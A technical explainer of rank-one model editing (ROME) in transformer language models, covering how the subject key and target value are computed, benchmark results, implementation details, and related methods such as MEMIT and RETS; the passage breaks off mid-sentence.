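# Choosing the subject key and the target value in rank-one fact editing (ROME)

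## What a rank-one edit is and why it needs a key and a value

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this by altering a single weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as a tool for their study of where GPT-style models store facts. ROME edits one fact at a time, and an edit to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

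A fact here consists of a subject s, a relation r and an object o. For example, in the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the subject is "Space Needle", the relation is the city it stands in, and the object is "Seattle". Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object with a new target o*, such as "Paris". False targets make good tests because the training text is unlikely to contain them, so if the edited model continues with "Paris", the edit is almost certainly the reason.

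Getting the model to complete one sentence with "Paris" is not enough to show that it knows the new fact. On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it, and set two conditions for knowing. The new fact should hold across changes of wording and context (generalization), and other facts should stay the same (specificity). After the edit, the model should give directions to Paris when asked how to get to the Space Needle, but still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

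### The parts of a transformer that the edit touches

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name "Space Needle" becomes the three tokens "Space", "Need" and "le" (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*). Each token starts as a vector of numbers, which the model's layers (48 in GPT-2 XL) revise in turn.

A layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens. GPT models read from left to right, so a token receives information only from tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. Both components add their output to the token's vector and overwrite nothing:

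new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix, W_in, expands the vector z that the MLP receives from the stream, usually to four times its width, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. In the small GPT-2-style model of Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, the expansion runs from 768 numbers to 3,072. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each number separately, letting large positive values through and holding most negative ones near zero. The second matrix, W, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

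k = σ(W_in z)

MLP output = W k

ROME changes W in one layer, the edited layer, and leaves every other weight alone.

### The second matrix as a store

The view of these layers as memories owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which examined the MLP's hidden units individually. Each unit has a vector in the first matrix, which the paper calls its key because it responds to certain patterns in the text, and a vector in the second matrix, which the paper calls its value because it pushes the prediction towards certain words. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern, such as text that ends in a time range, for each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model. But a typical input activated hundreds of units at once, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single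 unit in it.

For Meng and colleagues, the key is the whole vector k that enters W, and the value is the whole vector that W returns for it. No individual unit has to hold the fact. The finding that layers combine hundreds of units is consistent with this reading but does not prove it.

Rank-one editing is based on the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described separately in 1972. Suppose there are many keys kᵢ, each with a value vᵢ. A matrix W stores these pairs if each Wkᵢ is close to vᵢ, with the smallest possible total squared error. Retrieving a value then takes one matrix multiplication. ROME makes the working assumption that training has left W in this state. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, adopt this assumption only to describe what such editors write, not as a full account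 of how a model recalls a fact, which involves several stages.

In the example, W receives the tower's key at the token "le" and returns a value that later layers use to predict "Seattle". The edit has to make W return a new value, v*, for the same key. At "le" the model has not yet processed "is located in the city of", so the key identifies the tower but cannot depend on the relation that follows. The value v* therefore has to encode the relation as well as the target, which makes it closer to "stands in Paris" than to "Paris". The edit also works in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" is a separate association in the model, and Meng and colleagues say that changing it takes a second edit.

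### The update

ROME needs two vectors before it can change anything: k*, the subject's key, which it averages over several short contexts, and v*, which it finds by gradient descent. The new matrix W' is then

W' = W + L (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

L is a column vector that points from the value W now returns for k* to the value it should return, v*, and the denominator only sets its length. The other factor, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, is a row vector. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector, which is what "rank one" means. When the edited layer receives a key, the product of the row and the key is a single number, and the layer adds that multiple of L to its usual output. For k* itself, this number equals the denominator of L, so the two cancel and W' returns exactly v*. The row determines how strongly each key triggers the change that L describes.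 A rank-one edit has no other parts, so the method only requires choosing a key and a value.

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from tokens of every kind in Wikipedia articles. Almost every word produces a key with large components along certain directions, while components along other directions are usually small. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C shrinks its components along the first group of directions and enlarges those along the second, so that the edit responds to what distinguishes the tower's key from others. *CoRect* (2026) describes the formula as the solution to a problem with two competing aims, which are to return v* for k* and to keep the layer's outputs for ordinary keys as close as possible to what they were.

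A made-up example with two numbers per key shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in ordinary text the first number has an average square of 100 and the second an average square of 1, and that all other entries of C are zero. Let the tower's key be (10, 3) and an unrelated word's key be (10, 0). Without C, the unrelated word would receive 100/109, or about 92%, of the change meant for the tower, because the two keys share a large first component. With C, it receives 10%.

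### Why ROME reads the key at the last subject token

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by using causal tracing, in which they run the model on a factual prompt three times. In the first run, they record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens to obscure what the sentence is about. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one recorded vector at a chosen token and layer. If the correct answer becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the fact. When Hase and colleagues traced a prompt about the Space Needle, the noise alone reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

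Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18. They also ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token, and it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. There were exceptions, such as the fact about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" hardly mattered.

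Reading direction gives a simple reason for the choice of token. "Need" comes before "le", so at "Need" the model has not yet processed the whole name. In diffusion language models, by contrast, every token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in one such model, LLaDA-8B, an editor built on ROME was still at least 97.5% reliable when it wrote the change at the first subject token or at the average over the name.

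The evidence for the choice of layer is much weaker. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. If tracing showed where to edit, the facts with the strongest traces at a layer should also be the easiest to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that figure to 94.8%. ROME also succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, including layers far from where tracing located the fact. They do not dispute the importance of the last subject token, but they note that a fact-by-fact test would strengthen the case for it.

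### How the field measures an edit

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of factual questions. Each record contains a question, a rewording of it and an unrelated question, and an edit succeeds if the desired answer becomes the model's top choice. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the edited questions. The unrelated questions were a poor test of side effects. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly, and every edited model scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, even when the editing method did obvious damage elsewhere. Question-answering scores can also overstate how well an edit worked, because evaluators often use teacher forcing, in which they give the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer and score its prediction of the next one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method did worse when the model had to produce the answer by itself.

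To get a harder test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, each with its own test prompts. Applied to the Space Needle, its three main measures look like this:

| Measure | Prompts | Score: share of cases in which | Magnitude: average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The editing prompt | P(Paris) > P(Seattle) | P(Paris) − P(Seattle) |
| Paraphrase | Two rewordings of the editing prompt | P(Paris) > P(Seattle) | P(Paris) − P(Seattle) |
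| Neighborhood | Ten prompts about other things in Seattle | P(Seattle) > P(Paris) | P(Seattle) − P(Paris) |

The neighborhood prompts use subjects that share the original object because the model represents such subjects in similar ways, and an edit is most likely to spill over to them. In 2022 Meng and colleagues obtained these results, with the magnitudes in percentage points:

| Model | Efficacy score | Paraphrase score | Neighborhood score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase magnitude | Neighborhood magnitude |
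|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | −4.8 | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 62.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | −7.2 | −7.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 99.4 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

Other methods of the time did poorly on either generalization or specificity. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL scored 100.0 on efficacy and 87.9 on paraphrases, but its neighborhood score fell to 40.4. A version that limited the size of the weight changes had a neighborhood score of 70.3 but scored only 48.7 on paraphrases.

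ROME's results do not always carry over to newer models. Verma and colleagues applied it to layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured an efficacy of 50.78 on English CounterFact prompts. AlphaEdit, a later related method, reached 96.99 on the same model, so the model can be edited. ROME scored higher on German prompts (72.62) even though the edits were made in English, which suggests that the settings may be partly responsible for the low English score.

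The CounterFact scores are also limited because they only measure which of two objects is more likely. They don't detect general damage to the model, and they miss some spillover. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits raised the mean perplexity of GPT-2 XL, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.80 to 44.51. On CounterFact+, a stricter version of the benchmark from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), ROME's neighborhood score dropped from 0.79 to 0.33 in one comparison and from 0.76 to 0.14 in another.

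Checking only which object is more probable also hides the size of the margin. If the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, the edit counts as a full success. On GPT-2 XL, the target led the original object by an average of 97.9 points on the editing prompt but only 62.7 points on paraphrases, even though the paraphrase score was 96.4. The lower average could mean that most rewordings weaken the edit somewhat, or that a minority weaken it severely. CounterFact's paraphrases reword the relation and, as Hase and colleagues note, also put unrelated text in front of the sentence. Text in front of the subject changes the key that W receives.

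## Computing the subject key by averaging over random prefixes

W receives a slightly different key for "Space Needle" in every text. Attention in the layers below the edited one carries information from earlier words to the token "le", so the key after "My uncle proposed at the" differs from the key after "Tourists rarely skip the". GPT-2 also gives every position in the text its own vector, so even meaningless words in front of the name alter the key by moving the name along. But a rank-one edit has room for only one key. Meng and colleagues therefore place the subject after a number of short texts, the prefixes, and average the keys that result:

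k_avg = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is one of N prefixes, s is the subject, and k(xⱼ + s) is the key that enters W at the subject's last token when the model reads the prefix followed by the subject. The update uses the averaged key, k_avg, as k*.

### The procedure

Users of the original repository, Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (2022), request an edit by supplying a prompt with a gap for the subject, the subject itself and the target. In the README's example these are "{} plays the sport of", "LeBron James" and "football". A public port of the code then computes the key in four steps:

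1. The model writes the prefixes itself. It continues each of five opening words ("The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You") up to a set length, and the code puts a full stop after each result. The list also contains one empty prefix.
2. The code puts each prefix in front of the editing prompt, with the subject filled in. A typical text might be "Therefore the city decided to close. The Space Needle is located in the city of".
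3. The model reads each text, and the code records the activation that enters W at the subject's last token.
4. The code takes the mean of the recorded vectors, number by number.

In GPT-2 XL, each of these vectors has 6,400 numbers, four times the model's width of 1,600 (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*). None of the steps involves training. The port then multiplies the mean by C⁻¹ and rescales the result to length one. The rescaling doesn't affect the edit, because the denominator of L changes by the same factor.

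Step 2 differs from the formula, in which the text ends with the subject. The difference doesn't matter for "Space Needle is located in the city of", because words after the subject cannot affect the key, but it does matter when the prompt has words before the subject. Gupta and colleagues use the example "The president of USA is", with "John Cena" as the new object, and loosely describe the key as the representation of that whole phrase. If the subject is "USA", the final "is" does not affect the key. "The president of" does affect the key in the port, which places those words between the prefix and the subject, but not in the formula, which omits them. So when the relation comes first in the sentence, the port's key contains some information about it.

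### What the mean keeps and what it discards

The mean is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the recorded keys. Each key is the mean plus a deviation specific to its prefix, and averaging cancels most of the deviations. If the prefixes are independent, the error in a mean of 20 keys is about 22% (1/√20) as large as a typical single deviation.

The update formula provides another reason to use a mean. The share of the change that a key triggers is linear in the key, so its average over the prefixes is exactly 100% for any C, provided that both factors of the update use the averaged key. Some implementations do not meet this condition. With a key from one arbitrary context, the average share could differ from 100%, and if that key were unusual, the edit could be too weak in nearly every other context.

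But the average can hide large differences between contexts. Take again the made-up case with two numbers per key, in which C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the tower's key is (10, 3). Suppose that this key is the mean of two keys from two prefixes:

| Keys under the two prefixes | Mean | Share of the change that each receives |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) and (11, 4) | (10, 3) | 69% and 131% |
| (10, 0) and (10, 6) | (10, 3) | 10% and 190% |

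Both pairs produce the same edited matrix. With the second pair, however, the edit would have almost no effect in one context and cause almost twice the intended change in the other. The code discards this spread when it takes the mean. Twenty prefixes would be too few to estimate the spread well anyway, because 20 keys can vary around their mean along at most 19 directions out of 6,400.

One could instead keep all the keys and require W' to return v* for each of them. Gupta and colleagues extended ROME to write many key-value pairs at once and used the resulting method, EMMET, to edit up to 10,000 facts together. EMMET has to invert a matrix that compares every new key with every other, and they found this matrix was often so close to non-invertible that rounding errors became a problem. They stabilized it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry. The problem would probably be worse here, because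 keys for one subject under 20 prefixes resemble each other much more closely than EMMET's keys, which came from different facts. The update would also no longer be rank one.

### How many prefixes to use

Meng and colleagues describe the sampling differently in two parts of their paper. The main text describes 50 random token sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix on implementation lists 20 texts, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. With the appendix's numbers, the port would average 21 keys because of the added empty prefix.

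The port also generates its prefixes only once per session and reuses them for every later edit, so all facts edited in a session share the same random contexts, which change from one session to the next. These contexts are a narrow sample of those in which a reader might come across the Space Needle. All of them begin like an English sentence, and the length limit may cut them off mid-phrase before the full stop.

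The exact number seems to matter little, at least for the benchmark score. Meng and colleagues tried four ways of sampling:

| Prefixes | Overall CounterFact score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Ten of length 5 and ten of length 10 (the default) | 89.2 |
| The default plus ten of length 50 | 89.3 |
| Thirty of length 5 and thirty of length 10 | 89.2 |

Averaging the key over random prefixes raises the score by 3.1 points compared with a key computed without a prefix. Increasing the number of prefixes from 20 to 60 reduces the error in the mean from about 22% to 13% of a single key's standard deviation, but does not change the score. If the edit still fails on some rewordings, an inaccurate mean is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The cause could instead be the spread of keys around the mean, or the target value.

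Meng and colleagues report only the overall score for these variants, which is the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, so it is unclear which of the three accounts for the 3.1-point drop. If the other two scores stayed at their usual levels for GPT-2 XL, a drop to 86.1 could mean that the paraphrase score fell from 96.4 to about 86, or that the neighborhood score fell from 75.4 to about 69. A drop in the paraphrase score seems more likely, because CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated text before the subject, as the random prefixes do.

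The comparison also covers only one model and has no error margins. The effect may not come from the key alone, because the port passes the same prefixes to the routine that computes the value, and Meng and colleagues do not report whether the run without prefixes dropped them there as well. CounterFact's prompts are short, so the result for prefixes of length 50 does not show how well an edit holds up deep inside a long document.

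### Which token to read

Computing the key also requires choosing which token to take it from. When Meng and colleagues ran ROME at tokens other than the subject's last one, the edits had poor generalization, poor specificity or both.

At earlier tokens the name is incomplete, so an edit at "Space" could also affect the Space Shuttle. At tokens after the name, the key also depends on how the sentence expresses the relation. Rewording the sentence therefore changes the key, and a sentence about another landmark with the same wording produces a similar key.

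Software can change the token at which the key is read without the user noticing. In the port, a setting selects either a token of the subject or the last token of the whole prompt. But the function that applies the edit first copies the entire prompt into the subject field, so the code reads the key at the end of the prompt even when the setting selects the subject's last token. Such an edit tests a different method from the one that Meng and colleagues evaluated.

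Reading the key at the end of the name has a cost. As the key cannot depend on the relation, W receives exactly the same one in all three of these prompts:

- The Space Needle is located in the city of
- The Space Needle was designed by
- The Space Needle opened in the year

The layer therefore adds the same change in all three after an edit to the tower's location. No choice of prefixes can prevent this, so keeping "Paris" out of the other two answers depends entirely on the value and the later layers that use it.

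### Two edits to one subject

The same limitation causes a conflict when someone edits two facts about one subject. Suppose the first edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and the second changes its architect. Both edits use the same key k. ROME enforces its equation exactly, so W'k = v₁ after the first edit and W''k = v₂ after the second. The layer can return only one vector for k, so the first edit survives only if v₂ also encodes the Paris location. It may partly survive because the search for v₂ runs on the already edited model, but that search optimizes v₂ to change the architect.

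CounterFact could hardly expose the problem, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that averages 4.9, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, comparing series of edits to one subject with series in which every edit had a different subject. ROME did much worse when the edits shared a subject. So did MEMIT, a successor that spreads its changes over several layers and can write many facts at once, and PMET, a variant of MEMIT. Fine-tuning and two other methods were largely unaffected, but they were less successful to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

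Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits damage earlier ones by varying the last edit in a series. The first edit scored far lower when the last one had the same subject than when it had a different one. The damage also appears to be largely limited to the edited subjects. When they raised the number of MEMIT edits per subject on GPT-J from one to three, keeping the total number of edits fixed, efficacy and paraphrase scores fell, but the neighborhood score and perplexity did not change.

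When two MEMIT edits to GPT-J had the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit was much less effective than the first edit of a pair with different subjects. This comparison does not establish that the similar keys were the cause, because two facts about one person or building may also be related in other ways. It also did not test ROME. In ROME, though, it follows from the algebra that two edits with identical keys cannot store different values.

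Duan and colleagues offer no remedy. Writing both facts together does not help, because EMMET's exact constraints would then require two different values for one key. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking for keys that are not independent and removing their facts from the batch. For the Space Needle, that would mean giving up one of the two edits.

### Reading the key at the relation

If the problem is that the key contains no relation, one response is to read the key later in the sentence. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) proposes a method that does this, called RETS. Its motivating example is an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen. After ROME makes this edit, the model also gives answers connected with Britain to questions about his wife and other matters.

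Liu and colleagues first repeated causal tracing, adding noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a component's output at the last relation token raised the probability of the correct object by an average of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position. This result is limited as evidence because the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so restoring information there is bound to have a strong effect. They also translated the internal vectors at that token into words. The share of words that fitted the relation rose until about layer 36 of 48, and they chose that layer for the edit, twice as deep as ROME's.

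RETS still averages the key over several prefixes, but for "Marco Reus is a citizen of" it reads the key at "of". By then attention has brought in information about the player, so the key can depend on both subject and relation. But "Lionel Messi is a citizen of" produces a similar key. Liu and colleagues therefore collect keys from prompts with the same relation and other subjects, make them the columns of a matrix K_r, and replace C in the update with C + K_rK_rᵀ. The inverse of this sum shrinks what these keys have in common and leaves more weight on what is particular to Reus.

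To measure the benefit, they added questions about other relations of the edited subject to CounterFact. An answer counts as preserved if the model still finds it more probable than the new target. They chose questions that the unedited model answered correctly, so it scores 100. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Other relations of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
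| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without K_r | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

ROME damaged more than half of the other facts about the subject, which the standard CounterFact scores do not show. RETS preserved most of them but lost about 25 points on paraphrases. The pattern was similar in Llama 2, where RETS raised the score for other relations from 53.6 to 83.1 and lowered the paraphrase score from 93.4 to 74.6. The two methods had similar averages over the four measures, with RETS ahead by 1.3 points on GPT-2 XL and 1.0 on Llama 2, and behind by 1.0 on GPT-J.

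The row without K_r supports the explanation of why later tokens work badly. With a key from the end of the prompt and no correction for other subjects, the neighborhood score fell to 35.1, so the edit often spread to other subjects in sentences of the same form. The correction also reduced fluency, a measure that falls when generated text becomes repetitive, from 626.1 to 577.4.

Liu and colleagues also had the edited models generate text freely about the subject and compared it with texts about things that have the target property. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 34.7 on this comparison, ROME 42.0 and RETS 32.6. By this measure, ROME's edit, which is tied to the subject's name, improved the freely generated text, but RETS's edit, which is tied to the end of a relation phrase, did not.

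## Finding the target value by gradient descent

The model computes the Space Needle's key whenever it processes the name, so ROME only has to record it. The value is harder to obtain, because no text makes the edited layer output a vector that later layers would treat as "stands in Paris". ROME therefore searches for one by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output at the subject's last token to raise the probability the model assigns to "Paris". The weights stay fixed during this search, and ROME computes the new matrix W' only afterwards.

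### The objective

Meng and colleagues define v* as the vector z that gives the lowest value of

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ KL(z)

Here p is the editing prompt, xⱼ is one of N prefixes, and P_z is the probability the model assigns to the target when z replaces the edited layer's output at the subject's last token. The average over prefixes is the target term. KL(z) is the KL penalty, which limits changes in the model's predictions about the subject in a neutral prompt, and λ is its weight.

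A target probability of 100% adds nothing to the target term, while 10% adds 2.3 and 1% adds 4.6 (before dividing by N). Contexts in which the target is still improbable therefore dominate the term. If "Paris" had a probability of 95% after one prefix and 1% after another, the second context would account for about 99% of the term. The prefixes make the value more robust because the search cannot reach a low loss while the target is still very improbable in any of the sampled contexts.

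"Seattle" does not appear in the formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%.

The formula also contains the target only as a string of tokens, regardless of their meaning. In one CounterFact edit, the new fact is that Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", which refers to a kind of music in the database behind the benchmark. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and novels, and GPT-J wrote about livestock grazing in meadows. Meng and colleagues point out that the prompts don't indicate which meaning applies.

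All N texts in the search express the relation in the same words. They include no rewordings, such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?", and no questions about other relations, such as who the tower's architect was, for which "Paris" would be wrong. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) argues that this allows a shortcut in which the value produces the target directly, bypassing the computation that normally uses the relation.

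### The search, step by step

The public port of the code carries out the search as follows:

1. It puts each prefix, including the empty one, in front of the editing prompt and appends all of the target's tokens except the last. It also prepares the text "Space Needle is a" for the KL penalty.
2. It creates the shift vector d, which has as many numbers as the residual stream is wide (1,600 in GPT-2 XL), and sets them all to zero.
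3. The model reads all the texts, and in each one the port adds d to the edited layer's output at the subject's last token. On the first pass, the port also records v₀, the layer's original output for the editing prompt without a prefix.
4. The port takes the negative log-probability of each target token and averages it over the tokens and then over the prefixed texts. To this it adds the KL penalty and a penalty on the length of d.
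5. The search ends if the total is below 0.05 or if this was the last permitted pass.
6. Otherwise, the port computes the gradient, which shows how the total would respond to a small change in each number of d. The optimizer, Adam, then changes d so as to lower the total.
7. If d is now longer than c times the length of v₀, where c is a fixed setting, the port shortens it to that length without changing its direction. It then returns to step 3.

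When the search ends, the port sets v* = v₀ + d. For a target of T tokens, written o*₁ to o*_T, the loss in the code is

L(d) = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ −log P_d(o*ₜ | xⱼ + p + o*₁…o*ₜ₋₁) + λ KL(d) + w‖d‖/‖v₀‖²

where ‖d‖ is the length of d and w is the weight of the length penalty.

The texts are the same on every pass, so the loss changes only when d changes. *MobiEdit* (2025), an editor for mobile devices, takes advantage of this by caching its prefixes.

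### Replacing the output or adding to it

The formula replaces the layer's output with the same vector z in every context, which discards whatever the layer would have added in response to the words before the name. The code instead keeps each context's own output and adds the same d to it.

Suppose the layer's output is (4, 1) after one prefix, (2, 3) after another and (3, 2) with no prefix, and v* turns out to be (5, 6). Under the formula, the search tested (5, 6) in both prefixed contexts. Under the code, d is (5, 6) − (3, 2) = (2, 4), and the search added it to each output, testing (6, 5) in the first context and (4, 7) in the second.

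The code's version is closer to what happens after the edit. The edited layer adds a multiple of one vector to its usual output, so if both contexts receive the full change, it will output (6, 5) and (4, 7). A search that follows the formula would never try either of these vectors. The match is still imperfect, because the share of the change that the edited layer adds varies by context, while the search always adds all of d.

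### Targets of several tokens

Many targets have more than one token. Suppose the target is "New York City" and the model splits it into three tokens. The port then gives the model text ending in "is located in the city of New York" and scores three predictions: "New" after "of", "York" after "New", and "City" after "York". This is teacher forcing, so the search never checks how the model would continue after a wrong first token.

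Averaging the loss over tokens also makes the threshold easier to reach. After "New", a model probably assigns a high probability to "York" even without an edit. If the second and third tokens of a three-token target are already almost certain, the average falls below 0.05 once the first token's loss falls below 0.15, a probability of about 86%. A one-token target has to reach about 95%. An average loss of 0.05 per token corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.05T) for a whole target of T tokens, or about 61% for ten tokens.

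The port can also mishandle some names. It converts the shortened target back into text, joins it to the prompt and splits the result into tokens again. If a name cut off before its last token splits differently the second time, the port may compare the model's predictions with the wrong tokens.

A single vector at a single position has to produce the whole target, however long it is. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which deals with long-form edits, reports that a complex narrative often exceeds what one shift vector can encode, and that the model's generated text then collapses. A city's name contains much less to encode, so this limit matters mainly when someone wants to insert a passage rather than a fact.

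### Step size and the norm limit

Meng and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.5. Adam keeps two running averages for each number it adjusts, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the update, leaving weight decay aside, as

change = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is the corrected average of the gradient, v̂ is the corrected average of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

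At the first update, each average contains only one gradient, g. So m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, and every number in d moves up or down by about 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, the length of d is then about 0.5 × √1600 = 20.

This length is the same for every fact, however far the model is from predicting the target. Only the sign of each gradient matters at this point, so a number that barely affects "Paris" moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Both penalties are at their minimum when d is zero, so the target term alone determines the direction of the first update.

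In later updates, a number whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. But if the gradients kept their signs, 19 updates of 0.5 would move each number by 9.5 and make d about 380 long, so the cap on the number of steps does little to keep d short.

The norm limit in step 7 restricts the length of d to a multiple of the length of v₀, so the bound depends on the model. If the bound is below 20, the first update exceeds it and the port immediately cuts d back. Meng and colleagues do not mention a norm limit among the settings in their appendix, so someone reimplementing ROME from the paper alone would probably omit it. The original repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, has a separate file of default settings for each model, such as gpt2-xl.json.

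### Weight decay and the penalty on length

The appendix also gives a weight decay of 0.0015. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that the setting of the same name in the released code defaults to 0.5 for GPT-J. The two values cannot be compared directly because they enter the calculation in different ways.

Ordinary weight decay, in the form given in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, removes a fixed fraction of the adjusted vector at each update. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay of 0.0015, it removes 0.075% per update, or about 1.4% over 19 updates, which is too little to matter. The decay pulls the layer's whole output towards zero if the adjusted vector is z, as in the formula, or back towards its original value if the adjusted vector is d.

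The port instead adds w‖d‖/‖v₀‖² to the loss. The gradient of this penalty has constant length w/‖v₀‖², so the pull towards zero does not get stronger as d grows. A disabled line in the port would penalize the squared length ‖d‖², and its pull would grow in proportion to ‖d‖.

Dividing by the square of ‖v₀‖ makes the penalty depend on the scale of the model's activations, so the same w can have very different effects in two models. For example, if w is 0.5, v₀ has length 50 and d has length 100, the penalty is 0.5 × 100/2,500 = 0.02. In a model whose activations are ten times as long, a shift vector of the same relative size would incur a penalty of only 0.002.

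Other researchers do not always distinguish the published settings from the released ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) ran ROME with a weight decay of 0.5 and up to 50 steps, and attributed these settings to the original paper, whose appendix gives 0.0015 and 20. Studies that report using ROME's original settings may therefore have run different searches.

### When the search stops

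The search stops when the loss reaches 0.05 or after 20 passes. Neither penalty can be negative, so for the loss to reach 0.05, the target term must be below 0.05. Since e^(−0.05) is 0.951, the typical probability of a target token must then exceed 95%. In the made-up case with a length penalty of 0.02, the target term would have to fall below 0.03, which corresponds to a probability above 97%.

This threshold is far higher than the probability the models usually assign to true facts. In the causal tracing experiments, GPT-2 XL assigned the correct object a probability of 27.0% on average, and even the 92.3% for "Seattle" in Hase and colleagues' example is below the threshold. The search also continues well past the point at which CounterFact counts an edit as successful. The stopping rule thus selects a value that makes the target nearly certain, and edited models do assign their targets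 very high probability.

The 95% is a geometric mean over contexts, so the probability in individual contexts can be lower. With 21 contexts and a one-token target, one context could have a loss as high as 1.05 if the loss in all the others were zero. The target's probability in that context would be 35%.

The limit of 20 passes allows at most 19 updates, because the port computes the loss on the last pass and then stops without updating d. It does not check whether the search succeeded, so it writes the value into the matrix even if "Paris" is still improbable. MobiEdit found that some facts need more steps than others, and it stops each search once the model produces the target with a chosen level of confidence.

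### How MEMIT changes the value step

MEMIT optimizes the hidden state, meaning the whole residual-stream vector, after the last of the layers that it edits. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, so it searches for a vector to add to the stream after layer 8 at the subject's last token:

z = h + δ

Here h is the original hidden state and δ is MEMIT's shift vector. The published objective contains only the target term, averaged over prefixed prompts as in ROME, but in practice the search also includes penalties. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists weights for a KL penalty and weight decay among its MEMIT settings. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) reports that the MEMIT code stops the search once the loss drops below 0.05.

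This search is similar to ROME's, despite the change of notation. The stream after a layer is a sum that includes the MLP output, so adding a vector to the output of layer 8's MLP has the same effect as adding it to the stream after layer 8. The two searches differ in which layer they use, how they limit the vector, and what happens to the vector afterwards.

MEMIT limits the length of δ to a fraction of the length of h. When that fraction is below 1, it also limits how far the hidden state can turn away from its original direction. The largest possible angle is the arcsine of the fraction:

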